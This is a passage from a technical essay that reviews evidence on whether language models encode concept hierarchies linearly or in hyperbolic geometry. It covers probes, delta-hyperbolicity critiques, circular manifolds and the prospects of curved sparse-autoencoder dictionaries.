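Nava and Wyart then built a set of vectors from the formula f, without a language model, and ran Park and colleagues' test on them. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, but the steps from random parents were not. Even though these vectors had no noise, the parent-to-child steps were not exactly perpendicular.

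In the seven-word tree, too, the animal vector is nearly perpendicular to the step from animal to bird only when each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The cosine is then −0.02, compared with −0.60 when we use only the vectors for the words "animal" and "bird".

Park and colleagues' pattern is therefore real but approximate, and a model can produce it without a special mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart go further and say that function doesn't drive this geometry. Their evidence supports that claim about the geometry's origin, but it doesn't rule out that models use the geometry once they have it. A model could well use a pattern it learned from word counts.

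Their theory also predicts different distances than the sum-of-edges encoding does. The squared distance between two words d steps apart is 2(f(0) − f(d)), which is 2.79 at one step, 3.60 at two, 3.84 at three and 3.91 at four. These distances can separate an owl's parent from its distant relatives, but they barely distinguish three steps from four.

### Activations in the middle of the model

Linear structure is least surprising at the final layer. The output depends on dot products between the final hidden state and the unembeddings, so a model can make all bird words more likely only by moving that state in a direction their unembeddings share. Earlier layers aren't directly constrained in this way, and Park and colleagues' method for choosing the inner product doesn't apply to them.

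Nava and Wyart also tested activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2B and of Llama 3.2 1B, giving each model only a single word, such as "Animal". The activations matched the predicted eigenvectors better than the baselines did, but much less well than the unembeddings did. They tested only one layer and one kind of prompt per model, and a single word does little to elicit information about categories, so the test may underestimate the hierarchical structure in the activations.

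Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied prompts such as "Osaka is part of", where the right answer is the parent, Japan. For each level of a hierarchy, they approximated the model's computation from child to parent with a linear map. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the activations for places. They classified each new place by choosing the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the place's activation.

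They tested this on branches that they had left out of training. For example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only the facts that the model already knew. To test whether the directions affected the model's answers, they subtracted the direction for the true parent, added the direction for another, and checked whether the new parent became the more likely answer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

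| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parent identified | 68% | 52% | 89% | 93% | 72% |
| Answer changed as intended | 67% | 35% | 65% | 57% | 57% |

The method beat two simpler linear methods in every domain. Some of its errors affected only one step of a chain. For example, the method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, but at the next level up it chose fish instead of mammals. The relevant information occupied about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, and each domain had its own set. The models therefore don't seem to have one general direction for "is a kind of".

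These results are more relevant to SAEs than Park and colleagues' are, because they concern middle-layer activations and include an intervention. They don't show whether the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. The method also often failed on facts that the model got right, which leaves a fair amount unexplained.

### Trees inside a reasoning task

A model may also have to represent a tree it has just read about. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models a binary tree of three or seven randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes via a third. The main model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason step by step.

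They collected the activations for the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced them to the 10 directions in which they varied most. They then trained two linear probes:

- The distance probe projects the activations into five dimensions, so that the ordinary distance between two nodes matches the number of steps between them.
- The depth probe finds one direction along which a node's position matches its depth in the tree.

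Both probes did much better than probes trained on shuffled trees, especially from about layer 25 to 35. They were more accurate on the problems the model solved. A distance probe trained on the small trees still worked on trees three or four levels deep, but the depth probe's correlation with true depth fell to 0.2–0.3.

Dawes and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by removing the six dimensions found by the probes from the activations at layer 31 and having the model answer again. Accuracy on problems it had originally solved fell about as much as when they removed the six main directions of variation in its reasoning text. Removing the six main directions among the node activations reduced accuracy slightly more.

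This shows that the six dimensions matter for the task, but not that they matter because they encode a tree. The probes' dimensions came from the 10 in which the node activations varied most, so removing them probably also deleted other information about the nodes, such as each node's number. A more convincing test would move a node to a different place in the probe's subspace and check whether the model then gave the path for the new position.

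The evidence was weaker for ordinary reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a language model labeled which solution steps depended on which others. The probes' correlations with this structure were only 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Removing the distance probe's dimensions lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random dimensions. In a chat model of the same size, the drops were larger, at 33.8 and 6.2 points. On another set of hierarchical tasks, removing the probe's dimensions spoiled some correct answers but also fixed some wrong ones.

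The trees in the experiment were too small to reveal a need for curved space. Flat three-dimensional space can reproduce all the distances in a seven-node binary tree with a distortion of about 1.2. The hierarchy was also specific to the prompt, so the results don't show how the model stores lasting knowledge, such as the fact that owls are birds.

### A small probe on search embeddings

In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) looked for hierarchy in embedding models like those Peng and colleagues tested. They chose models trained so that the first 64 or 128 numbers of a vector are usable without the rest. Matryoshka SAEs apply the same nesting idea to latents. Texts in the same category were closer together when compared on the first few dimensions than on the last few or on the same number chosen at random. This held in all three models, in most of the conditions they tried.

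The PEEL probe leaves the embedding model unchanged. It applies one linear layer to a concept's vector, sets negative results to zero, and trains the 128 outputs as an order embedding. It has about 98,000 parameters and takes roughly four seconds to train. An algorithm then finds the tree that violates the order least, and another step adds links for concepts with several parents.

Kim and Joe trained the probe on 80% of the links in a hierarchy of 8,033 Wikipedia categories. They used a score that compares the overall shape of two graphs, with a maximum of 1. The probe scored 0.885 on the whole hierarchy and, without further training, 0.931 on 61 subject categories from a repository of scientific papers.

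The individual links were much less accurate. Only about 11% of the Wikipedia links that PEEL proposed were exactly right, and it recovered about 11% of the true ones, although most of those had been in its training data. In the scientific hierarchy, it found 18 of 60 links. PEEL assigned 99% of concepts a different parent when it used a different number of dimensions from each embedding. It therefore captures roughly which concepts are general and which are close together, but it does not reliably identify a concept's parent, such as bird for owl.

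A check without the probe supports the view that the embeddings already contained information about generality, which the probe's training turned into an order. A measure computed directly from the embeddings identified the more general concept in 69% of parent–child pairs and in 91% of pairs at least two levels apart. But the coordinates of the raw embeddings satisfied the "parent no larger than child" rule no better than chance.

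### What would have counted against the linear account

Each of these experiments could have failed, but they used different vectors, and only some of them used the kind that SAEs usually decompose:

| Study | Vectors tested | Result that would have counted against linear hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Unembeddings | Held-out birds don't share a direction, or true parents give the same angles as random ones |
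| Nava and Wyart | Word2vec-style vectors and unembeddings, with a smaller test on middle layers | The leading eigenvectors mix branches as much as they do for shuffled words |
| Sakata and colleagues | Middle-layer activations | Directions fail on new branches, or adding them doesn't change the answer |
| Dawes and colleagues | Activations at every layer, with the main removal at layer 31 | Probes do no better than on shuffled trees, or removal is harmless |
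| Kim and Joe | Embeddings of concept names | The probe fails on a new subject area |

None of these failures occurred, so we can reasonably conclude that linear methods can recover a good deal of hierarchical information from models. For middle layers, the evidence comes mainly from Sakata and colleagues' work.

A linear classifier can succeed even when a curved geometry might describe the activations better. Suppose a model stored the animal tree in a hyperbolic disc, with birds on the left and mammals on the right. A straight line would still separate the two branches, although the underlying distances were hyperbolic. The studies mostly compared their methods with shuffled labels, random directions or other linear methods, and Kim and Joe leave a direct comparison with a hyperbolic encoder to future work. To tell whether the geometry is flat or curved, researchers have to examine the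 distances between activations, not just whether a direction can pick out the birds.

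## Whether activations are arranged like a tree

The most common test of whether distances are tree-like is delta-hyperbolicity, which Mikhail Gromov introduced in 1987. It uses only the distances between points, so researchers can apply it to activations without knowing which concepts the activations represent. Several studies have concluded from it that language models arrange tokens like a tree, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Random points in a high-dimensional flat space also get scores close to a perfect tree's, and the largest study reports values that its own formula can't produce.

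### The four-point rule

Four points a, b, c and d form two pairs in three different ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances:

- d(a,b) + d(c,d)
- d(a,c) + d(b,d)
- d(a,d) + d(b,c)

Delta-hyperbolicity, or δ, is half the gap between the two largest sums:

δ = (largest sum − second-largest sum) / 2

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is 0. For example, owl and robin are two steps apart, and so are dog and cat, which gives a sum of 4. Each bird is four steps from each mammal, so the other two sums are both 8.

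In a square with sides of length 1, by contrast, each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2 and the diagonals add up to 2√2, or about 2.83, so δ for the four corners is about 0.41. Doubling every distance would double δ, so researchers usually divide it by the diameter, the largest distance in the set. The square's diameter is √2, which gives a ratio of 0.29.

For larger sets, researchers compute δ for many groups of four and take the maximum or the average. A ratio slightly above 0 can still be consistent with a tree. In the sum-of-edges encoding, squared distances match the tree exactly, but ordinary distances give a ratio of 0.03 for the chain owl, bird, animal, mammal.

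### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

The largest study of this kind appeared in September 2026. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested ten open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used prompts about mathematics, code, ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 groups of four token activations, estimated δ from ordinary flat distances, and divided it by the diameter. This produced 818,904 measurements. The medians for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B were:

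| Prompts | Input embeddings | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Code | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Pronouns | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Misconceptions | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

Across the six larger models, final-layer medians ranged from 0.405 to 0.694. The researchers conclude that middle layers are far from tree-like and that final layers are more tree-like, perhaps because the model compresses its activations towards what it needs to predict the next token. The number of parameters made little difference.

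However, the ratio can't exceed 0.5 for any kind of distance. Suppose the largest sum is d(a,b) + d(c,d). The direct route from a to b is no longer than the route through c or the route through d. Adding these two inequalities gives

2·d(a,b) ≤ d(a,c) + d(b,c) + d(a,d) + d(b,d)

The right-hand side is the total of the other two sums, so it is at most twice the second-largest sum. The second-largest sum is therefore at least d(a,b) and, by the same argument, at least d(c,d). This means the second-largest sum is at least half the largest, and δ is at most half the smaller of d(a,b) and d(c,d). Neither distance exceeds the diameter, so the ratio is at most 0.5.

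For flat distances the limit is lower still, because they also obey Ptolemy's inequality:

d(a,b)·d(c,d) ≤ d(a,c)·d(b,d) + d(a,d)·d(b,c)

If both distances in the largest sum equal the diameter D, and S is the second-largest sum, then the left-hand side is D². Each product on the right is at most (S/2)², so D² ≤ S²/2 and S is at least √2·D. Then δ is at most (2D − √2·D)/2, or about 0.29D. If either distance is shorter than D, the two inequalities together give a smaller upper limit on δ. A square reaches the 0.29D limit exactly, so no arrangement of points in flat space has a larger δ relative to its diameter.

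Every median in the table is above the 0.29 limit. The *Atlas* gives no other estimator that would explain this, so the printed values can't be the statistic as the paper defines it. Leaving out the division by 2 would raise the limit only to 0.59, still far below 0.995. The limit also applies to each group of four separately, so it holds whether the researchers took a maximum or an average.

Some of the comparisons may still reflect a real difference in the activations. On code prompts, for example, the coding version of Qwen scored 0.438 and the base version 0.676, and a similar gap appeared on code the models had written. But until someone identifies the formula used to calculate these scores, they aren't evidence for or against a tree-like arrangement.

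### Why flat data can look like a tree

Even when calculated correctly, the ratio of δ to the diameter can be misleading, because a single distant token can make it small however the other tokens are arranged. Suppose all but one of a prompt's tokens are within a distance r of one another, and the last token is at least R away from them. In any group of four that includes the distant token, each of the three sums contains a distance of at most r, so δ is at most r/2. The same limit applies to groups without the distant token. The diameter is at least R, so the ratio is at most r/(2R).

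If we add a fifth point 100 units away from the square, the ratio falls from 0.29 to less than 0.01, although the square hasn't changed. The original four points are now a small cluster at the end of a long branch. Many language models have a similar outlier in their middle layers, where the first token of a prompt has a much longer activation than the rest. A correct calculation could therefore give values near 0 in the same layers where the *Atlas* reports values near 1.

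High dimensionality has a similar effect. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (2024) considers random points from a normal distribution in flat space. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between the points become nearly equal, so the three sums do too, and δ approaches 0. In 4,096 dimensions, the average δ is about 0.005 of the typical distance. The paper warns against concluding from a low δ that such points come from a hyperbolic space.

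*Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations that sampled points from spaces of positive and negative curvature and measured the distances within each space. Estimates of δ fell as the number of dimensions rose, whatever the curvature. The paper suggests that more dimensions may make a dataset more hyperbolic, but the estimates also fell on spheres, which curve the opposite way from hyperbolic space. A simpler explanation is that δ partly measures the number of dimensions.

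The statistic can also miss a real hierarchy. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) studied trees with extra links that join the nodes at each level into a ring. These graphs have a low δ, but adding some random links between the leaves will probably raise it to about the size of the graph's diameter. A few accidental similarities between distant concepts could therefore hide an otherwise clear hierarchy.

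A convincing measurement would have to exclude outlying tokens and compare the result with that for the same number of random vectors with matching lengths and dimension. The *Atlas* mentions a control with an untrained model but doesn't give the control's results.

### Token embeddings and word frequency

Supporters of hyperbolic language models often start from token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer. In *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Menglin Yang, Ram Samarth B B and colleagues (2024) calculated twice δ divided by the diameter for the embeddings of the tokens in each prompt. The averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.12 across four models and four sets of mathematics problems, which they took as a sign of a strong tree-like structure.

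They compared these values with 0.99 for a sphere, but they measured distances on the sphere along its surface and distances between embeddings in a straight line. Scores based on straight-line distances can't exceed 0.59 on their scale, so random points are a better comparison. LLaMA3-8B's embeddings, which have 4,096 dimensions, scored 0.06 to 0.08. By a rough estimate, a hundred random points in that many dimensions would score about 0.05, so the embeddings are no more tree-like than random points.

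The final layers of two Gemma models scored higher than the embeddings, from 0.16 to 0.31, so they looked less tree-like. On this scale, the final-layer values in the *Atlas* would be 0.81 to 1.39, but the maximum possible value is 1.

Menglin Yang and colleagues also found that general words have shorter embeddings than specific ones, much as Poincaré embeddings place general nouns near the centre. For LLaMA3-8B, the averages were:

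| Words | Frequency in the data | Length of embedding |
|---|---|---|
| to, in, have, that, and, is, for | 4,937 | 0.353 |
| how, much, many, time, cost | 2,710 | 0.456 |
| animal, fruit, number, color, size | 293 | 0.499 |
| dog, cow, apple, purple, small and others | 97 | 0.569 |

Embedding lengths follow word frequency just as well as they follow generality. The shortest embeddings belong to words like "to" and "is", which aren't general concepts that include specific ones like "dog". The researchers acknowledge that the link between frequency and length is only a correlation, and that a skewed distribution of word frequencies doesn't guarantee a hierarchy.

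Frequency alone could produce both findings. For example, four vectors with the lengths in the table could all be at right angles to one another. Their directions would contain no tree, since every pair would be separated by the same angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between two of them would be the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The three sums of distances would then be 1.346, 1.340 and 1.333, so twice δ divided by the diameter would be about 0.007. These vectors would look more tree-like than the real embeddings, with common words near the centre and rare ones farther out.

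Words that are more common than their parents in the hierarchy, such as "dog" under "mammal", could distinguish between the two explanations. If length reflects the hierarchy, "mammal" should have the shorter embedding, and if it reflects frequency, "dog" should.

### What hyperbolic models add to the evidence

The same researchers used their findings to design HypLoRA, a method for fine-tuning a language model, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. LoRA, its flat counterpart, freezes the model's weights. For each input vector x, it adds a small learned correction BAx to the output, where A and B are narrow matrices. HypLoRA maps x into hyperbolic space, applies A and B there, and maps the result back.

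On mathematics problems, HypLoRA raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 88.3%, compared with 80.8% for LoRA and 82.5% for DoRA, another flat method. The advantage was much smaller for some other models, such as Gemma-7B, which scored 71.2% with HypLoRA and 71.0% with DoRA.

These improvements don't show that the model's activations are hyperbolic. With the mappings in the paper, HypLoRA's correction always points in the same direction as BAx, and only its length changes. For short vectors, the researchers approximate it as

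(1 + ‖x‖²/(6K)) · BAx

where the curvature is −1/K. An adapter in flat space could use the same length-dependent factor. Comparing HypLoRA with ordinary LoRA therefore doesn't show whether the benefit comes from matching a hierarchy or simply from giving longer vectors a larger correction.

He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, another NeurIPS paper, measured curvature locally. They linked each final-layer token vector to its nearest neighbours and computed the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of each link:

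κ = 1 − W/d

Here d is the number of steps between two tokens, and W is the average distance from one token's neighbours to the other's when they are matched as closely as possible. In a tree where every node has three neighbours, κ is about −0.67 for each link, and in a square grid it is 0. The language models had mostly negative κ, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of hierarchy. But a random network with few links also has negative curvature, because neighbouring nodes rarely share neighbours. Without a comparison to random vectors, this result has the same weakness as a low δ.

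He and colleagues then trained language models that operate entirely in hyperbolic space. Their billion-parameter model averaged 24.9% on five multiple-choice tests, compared with 23.9% for a flat model trained on the same 5 billion tokens. Four of the tests normally offer four options and one offers five, so guessing would average about 24%, and neither model did clearly better than that. Even a large advantage would show only that hyperbolic models can learn well, not that flat models arrange their activations hyperbolically.

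An older paper, *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, made a fairer comparison. It trained flat and hyperbolic probes to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from its word vectors. On layer 7 of the smaller BERT model, the hyperbolic probe recovered 83.7% of the tree's links and the flat probe 79.8%. The advantage was larger for long sentences. On vectors that contained only word order, the hyperbolic probe did worse than the flat one, at 45.7% against 48.9%, so its advantage on BERT wasn't just a general ability to produce better trees from any vectors.

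As the hyperbolic probe's curvature approached 0, its scores approached those of the flat probe. This is the best evidence here that curvature can help, at least for grammar. However, the hyperbolic probe also transforms the vectors nonlinearly before measuring distances, and this nonlinearity disappears along with the curvature. A flat probe with a similar nonlinearity might score as well.

### Circles and other shapes

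Some concepts don't form a tree. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day or the temperature. When they plotted the activations along their main directions of variation, the days of the week formed a circle, as in earlier research, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. The researchers call these smooth, low-dimensional shapes manifolds.

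A circle is as far from a tree as Euclidean distances allow, because four evenly spaced points on it form a square, which has the largest possible δ relative to its diameter. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday have a δ of about 0.20 of the diameter, roughly two-thirds of that maximum.

Position along the shape seems to affect the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Similar interventions worked for colours and temperatures. But smooth changes alone don't prove that the model relies on the curve rather than on straight lines between neighbouring days.

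A curved shape doesn't require a curved space. If u and v are two perpendicular directions, a weekday at angle θ on the circle is

cos θ · u + sin θ · v

A point on a circular feature is a sum of vectors, and it can be added to the vectors for everything else in the activation. In Bhalla and colleagues' mathematical model, each activation is likewise a sum of points from several manifolds. Circular features are therefore evidence against the idea that every concept has one direction, but not against a linear decoder.

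They do make SAEs harder to interpret. Ideally, a few latents would span the plane of the weekday circle and represent every day by firing at different strengths, which the researchers call capture. At the other extreme, called shattering, each day has its own latent. Dilution falls between the two, with many latents covering overlapping parts of the shape. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the same researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives temperature as an example. One latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and neither reveals the scale that connects them.

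In artificial data with known shapes, TopK SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents fired at a time. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE, including Matryoshka, and found dilution. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each shape occupied. Matryoshka training, which helps with hierarchies, therefore didn't solve this problem.

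### What a tree would leave out

A dictionary that used trees for everything would make the seven days children of "day of the week". This is correct but incomplete, because siblings in a tree are all equally far apart. The tree wouldn't record that Tuesday is next to Monday, or that the week starts again after Sunday.

Years are harder to fit into a tree. Most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. The year 1987 belongs to both the 1980s and the years ending in 7. A design that allows each latent only one parent would need two latents for 1987, just as it would for "dog" under "mammal" and "pet".

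Placing every concept far from the centre of hyperbolic space would also obscure circles. In flat space, if the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the days farthest from Monday are 2.25 times as far away as its neighbours. On a circle of radius 0.999 in the Poincaré ball, they are only 1.12 times as far away. Such similar distances help separate the branches of a tree, but they nearly erase the order of the days. A circle close to the centre would keep its shape, so a hyperbolic dictionary would need to treat cyclic concepts differently from hierarchical ones.

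These cases are hard to distinguish by their firing patterns. Latents for different weekdays rarely fire together, and neither do latents for different kinds of bird. Bhalla and colleagues therefore first find groups of related latents, then examine each group's shape. They use an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for how often each fires and for the influence of the others. Two latents can be in the same group whether their link is positive or negative. The researchers then plot the activations in the space spanned by each group's decoder vectors.

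With three known concepts, these links separated the groups well, while similarity between decoder vectors did not. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The method lets a researcher find a tree in one group and a circle in another without choosing either shape in advance. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the boundaries between groups.

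## Whether a curved dictionary would be faithful to the model

Even if some activations are tree-like, a curved dictionary could reconstruct them accurately and still misdescribe how the model works. A dictionary is faithful if its parts correspond to quantities the model uses in its computation. Removing the owl part of an activation should then have the effect the dictionary predicts. Linear dictionaries start with an advantage because a language model's layers pass on information by adding vectors. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a hyperbolic, cone or box SAE trained on a language model's activations, so all the experimental evidence is indirect.

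### Sparse coding in a curved space

Ordinary addition doesn't work in a curved space, because the sum of two points may not lie in the space. The usual solution is to add in a tangent space, a flat space that touches the curved one at a single point x. Two functions convert between the spaces. Log_x(a) is an arrow that starts at x, points along the shortest path to a, and is as long as that path. Exp_x(v) is the point reached by leaving x in the direction of the arrow v and following the curved space's version of a straight line for the length of v.

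Chakraborty, Banerjee and Vemuri (2018), in *Dictionary Learning and Sparse Coding on Statistical Manifolds*, describe how Xie and colleagues used these functions to build dictionaries for many kinds of curved space. The dictionary is a set of points a₁, a₂ and so on. To encode a data point x, the method turns each dictionary point into an arrow at x, adds up a few of the arrows with weights w, and follows the result back into the curved space:

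x̂ = Exp_x(Σⱼ wⱼ Log_x(aⱼ)), where Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

The reconstruction is perfect when the weighted arrows sum to zero. In flat space, the arrow from x to aⱼ is aⱼ − x, and the formula reduces to the usual weighted sum, x̂ = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ. The weights must add up to 1 because otherwise they could all be 0, which would give x̂ = x without using the dictionary.

This rule replaces sums with weighted averages. In the earlier example, an owl token's activation was p + c, which isn't a weighted average of p and c. Even in flat space, a dictionary with this rule would need the longer vectors 2p and 2c to represent the owl, plus a point at the origin to represent a plain bird as the average of 2p and 0. The rule exists because an ordinary sparsity penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, makes sense only if the space has an origin. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a curved space has no natural origin.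 For probability distributions, which also form a curved space, they found a way to get sparse weights without any penalty.

A second problem is that the arrows depend on x. In flat space this dependence cancels out, but in hyperbolic space the arrow for "bird" can have a different direction and length on every token, so there is no single bird vector for a researcher to inspect or subtract.

A designer could instead use the tangent space at the centre of the ball for every token:

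x̂ = Exp₀(Σⱼ wⱼ Log₀(aⱼ))

Each concept now has a fixed vector, Log₀(aⱼ), and the weights no longer have to add up to 1. But activations are flat vectors, so the designer has to map them into the ball first, most simply with Exp₀. Mapping the reconstruction back with Log₀ then gives a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which is what an ordinary SAE decoder computes. The only remaining difference is that training might measure errors by hyperbolic distance. A curved decoder of this kind is therefore either equivalent to a linear one or has no fixed vector for each concept.

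### Adding and removing concepts

After each layer, a language model adds the layer's output to the activation, and units in the next layer take dot products with the result. Suppose an owl token's activation is p + c + r, where r is everything unrelated to owls or birds. A unit with weights w computes

w·(p + c + r) = w·p + w·c + w·r

Removing the owl part changes this number by w·c, whatever r contains. Models usually rescale the activation before taking dot products, and later nonlinear steps can make the final effect depend on the context. Still, a researcher can subtract the same vector on every token and know exactly what has changed in the activation.

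Hyperbolic space has its own kind of addition, called Möbius addition, which Patil and colleagues trace to work by Ungar. In a ball of radius 1, it is

x ⊕ y = ((1 + 2x·y + ‖y‖²)x + (1 − ‖x‖²)y) / (1 + 2x·y + ‖x‖²‖y‖²)

The formula treats x and y differently, so the order matters. For example, if "bird" is the point (0.5, 0) and "owl" is the point (0, 0.5), we get:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
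| Ordinary addition, in either order | (0.5, 0.5) |
| bird ⊕ owl | (0.59, 0.35) |
| owl ⊕ bird | (0.35, 0.59) |
| (bird ⊕ owl) ⊕ (−owl) | (0.69, 0.07) |
| (−owl) ⊕ (bird ⊕ owl) | (0.58, −0.38) |

The last two rows are attempts to remove the owl, and neither gets back to the bird at (0.5, 0). Adding −bird on the left recovers the owl exactly, because bird came first. To remove a concept from the middle of a longer sum, a researcher would have to remove everything before it, then the concept itself, and then add the earlier concepts back. The change would depend on all the other concepts. Grouping also matters, since (bird ⊕ owl) ⊕ (−owl) in the table does not equal (0.5, 0), but bird ⊕ (owl ⊕ (−owl)) does.

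A hierarchy could supply the order in which a hyperbolic decoder adds features along a single chain, such as animal first, then bird, then owl. But the token "owl" is also a noun and starts with O, and there is no obvious reason to add either of these features before or after "bird".

Keeping the points close to the centre would make the order matter much less. If "bird" and "owl" are 0.05 from the centre instead of 0.5, bird ⊕ owl is about (0.0501, 0.0499), almost the ordinary sum. But the space near the centre is almost flat, so trees fit there no better than in flat space.

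### Steering through a curved probe

The closest existing method to a curved dictionary for language models is a curved probe used for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to map activations into a 128-dimensional Poincaré ball. The more confident the model is about its next token, the closer the network places the activation to a learned point on the ball's edge. When uncertainty is high, the method moves the mapped point a fixed hyperbolic distance towards that edge point, then searches for a change to the original activation that would produce this move.

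On three models and two sets of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy in five of six cases, by up to 1.8 percentage points. That is nine more correct answers on the 500-problem set, or about 24 on the larger one. When the researchers tried a flat probe with edits of the same size on the smallest model, accuracy fell. This comparison favours the hyperbolic probe, because they had chosen its step length for that model using the same test problems.

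The result suggests that curved coordinates can help choose an edit, but the edit is still an ordinary vector added to a flat activation. Many changes to the activation could produce the same move in the ball, so the method needs up to four rounds of approximation to find one. The method also tracks only uncertainty and doesn't try to divide the activation into concepts.

Other steering research suggests that a straight line is not always the best path between two activations. *Curveball Steering* (2026) estimated distances along the surface on which activations seem to lie and found them much longer than straight-line distances in many regions. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) treats straight-line steering as the shortest path under one particular choice of distance. These findings are a good reason to be careful with large linear edits, which may produce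 activations that the model never normally has.

They don't support a hyperbolic decoder in particular. On a circle like the one for weekdays, the path along the circle to the opposite point is 1.57 times as long as the straight line across, even though the circle lies in a flat space.

### A map over finished latents

A hyperbolic map of a flat SAE's trained latents avoids all these problems, because it requires no assumption about how the model combines concepts. A reader who finds "owl" on the map can still look up its ordinary vector and subtract it from an activation.

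*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) gives an example of such a tool. It takes a trained SAE and helps readers explore the latents for a selected set of concepts, arranged by how those latents are connected. A hyperbolic layout could do the same for a large hierarchy, but it would inherit any mistakes in the SAE, including absorption.

### Hyperbolic models that are nearly flat

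Hyperbolic models of images and text show what can go wrong when training sets the curvature. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) examined seven released models from the MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families, which place images and captions in the same hyperbolic space. General concepts should be near the centre, with more specific ones inside their entailment cones.

A small curvature has little effect on points near the centre but a large effect far from it, so Kim and colleagues measured the product

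u = √c · ρ

where the curvature is −c and ρ is a point's distance from the centre in the coordinates these models use. Hyperbolic space stretches distances by a factor of u/arsinh(u), which reaches 1.10 when u is about 0.84. The largest value they observed for images was 0.37, where the factor is only 1.022. In two of the models, the median ratio of hyperbolic distance to straight-line distance was 0.998 to 0.999.

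At this scale, curved space has almost no advantage over flat space for representing trees. For two points at right angles with u = 0.37, the direct path is 0.715 times as long as the path through the centre, compared with 0.707 in flat space and 1 in a tree.

The cones had a related problem. The angle between a cone's axis and its side is

ω = arcsin(2K/u)

where K is a constant, and the cone is fully open, at 90°, whenever u is 2K or less. With K = 0.1, for example, every concept with u up to 0.2 has a fully open cone. Kim and colleagues found that the cones for text were fully open or nearly so. Few children were outside their parents' cones, but cones this wide would contain most unrelated concepts too, so the low number of violations didn't show that the models had learned an order.

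Training can reach this state through a shortcut. Suppose a parent has ρ = 1, K = 0.1 and c starts at 1. The parent's cone then has an angle of 11.5°, and training penalises every child outside it. If c falls to 0.04, the cone opens to 90° and most of these penalties vanish, even though no concept has moved. Kim and colleagues retrained models from two of the families and found that the cone penalty pushed the curvature down at every step they examined during the collapse. But curvature also fell in models trained without the penalty, so the shortcut can't be the only cause.

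The researchers also tested whether children were farther from the centre than their own parents, beyond what they would expect from shuffled pairs. They found no reliable effect in the released models. However, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13.5 percentage points, and the largest difference in a released model was about 5, so it could have missed a modest hierarchy in these models. Kim and colleagues also found small signs of order within individual branches, and don't rule out that other hyperbolic designs would work better.

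Putting an SAE's latents in hyperbolic space doesn't ensure that the curvature has any effect. If training can adjust the curvature, a hyperbolic SAE might become an almost flat one with more complicated equations. Reporting u would show whether this had happened.

### Concept bottlenecks with cones

The most favourable evidence comes from classifiers called concept bottleneck models, which score an image on named concepts and then use only those scores to predict its class. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one on top of HyCoCLIP without retraining it. A language model suggests the concepts, and HyCoCLIP places them and the images in hyperbolic space. The score for concept i is

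aᵢ = max(0, η − φᵢ/ωᵢ)

where φᵢ is the angle between the concept's outward direction and the path to the image, ωᵢ is the angle of the concept's cone as defined above, and η sets how strict the test is. With η = 1 and a cone of 40°, an image at 10° scores 0.75, and one at 50° scores 0. Many scores are therefore exactly zero without a sparsity penalty.

On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, this method reached 72.2% accuracy. A standard method that scores concepts by cosine similarity reached 69.5% with the same HyCoCLIP model, and 67.9% with a flat model trained on the same images and captions. Most of the improvement over the flat model came from the new scoring rule, and the rest came from switching to HyCoCLIP.

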